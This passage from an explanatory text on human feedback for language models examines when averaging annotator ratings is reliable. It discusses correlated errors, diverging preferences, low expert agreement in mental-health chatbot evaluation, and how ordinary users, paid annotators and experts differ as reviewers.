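*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a case in which averaging works well. Annotators judge some items carefully and, in effect, flip a coin on the rest. Suppose they judge 60% of items carefully and get all of those right. They also get half of the rest right by chance, so each annotator is right 80% of the time, and a majority of five is right 94% of the time.

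This works only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If five reviewers check only the final figure, all of them will approve the hotel bill in which an invented discount cancels the excess tax. Real annotators' inconsistency can also lean in particular directions rather than vary at random, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's view of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

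Averaging also fails when people want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had compared the same answers. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of these disagreements came from unclear requests or differences in taste. For example, annotators disagreed over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the disagreements examined in one dataset and 24% in the other.

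If 60% of people prefer the long answer, a majority vote records the long answer as better and treats the other 40% as mistaken. Reward models trained on such labels favoured one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't solve this. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at telling when people would disagree.

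When reviewers agree poorly, averaging their ratings may or may not produce a reliable score. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability...*, experts who rated simulated counselling sessions agreed poorly on four scales, including the overall one, with a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert (1 would be perfect). For averages over eight to ten experts, the estimated reliability was 0.79 to 0.84, so another panel would probably arrive at similar averages. On a fifth scale it was only 0.30, partly because the simulated clients rarely gave the counsellor a chance to show the skill in question, a problem that adding experts wouldn't fix.

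*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found similarly low agreement among three psychiatrists but drew the opposite conclusion. The psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to made-up mental health messages on eight scales, with a reliability of 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous. Interviews showed that each had a consistent approach. One put safety first, another focused most on keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

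Suppose one psychiatrist gives a response five out of five because it keeps a suicidal user talking, and another gives it one because it doesn't send the user to emergency services. Their average score of three suggests a mediocre response, though neither psychiatrist thinks it is mediocre. A larger panel would make the average more stable but wouldn't settle which approach the chatbot should follow. Critiques would help more because they show the developer which approaches it has to choose between. With only three psychiatrists, though, the study can't show how common each approach is.

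Jafari and colleagues also found that the psychiatrists relied more on an overall sense of risk than on distinctions between the eight scales. Eight ratings from one person may therefore contain little more information than one, which is a reason to be careful with detailed rating forms.

### Users, paid annotators and experts

*Ordinary users* know what they wanted, and sometimes they have facts that nobody else has, such as the hotel contract. They can best judge whether an answer suits them, and Shankar and colleagues' participants could explain their wishes in a few minutes without technical knowledge. But users have their own work to do and don't have to give feedback. Those who do may be more motivated than people who review for pay or credit. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that reviewers who will use the system themselves might keep up the quality of their feedback for longer.

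*Paid annotators* can review far more outputs, but they often lack the information to judge them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators who saw only a conversation and two answers improved a reward model by 0.4 points. With search engines and help from strong language models, they improved it by 3.2 points. The kind of feedback was the same in both cases, so the gap shows how much depends on what reviewers can look up, though some of it may be due to the models' judgment rather than the annotators'. An annotator without the contract can mark a multiplication error in the hotel bill but can only guess at the correct tax rate.

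*Experts* are needed when only someone who knows the subject can see the error, such as a wrong dose in a clinical note. They can also explain and correct it. However, like the experts in law and programming described earlier, they may recognise that something is wrong without finding the error. On questions such as how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user, the answer can depend on which expert is chosen.
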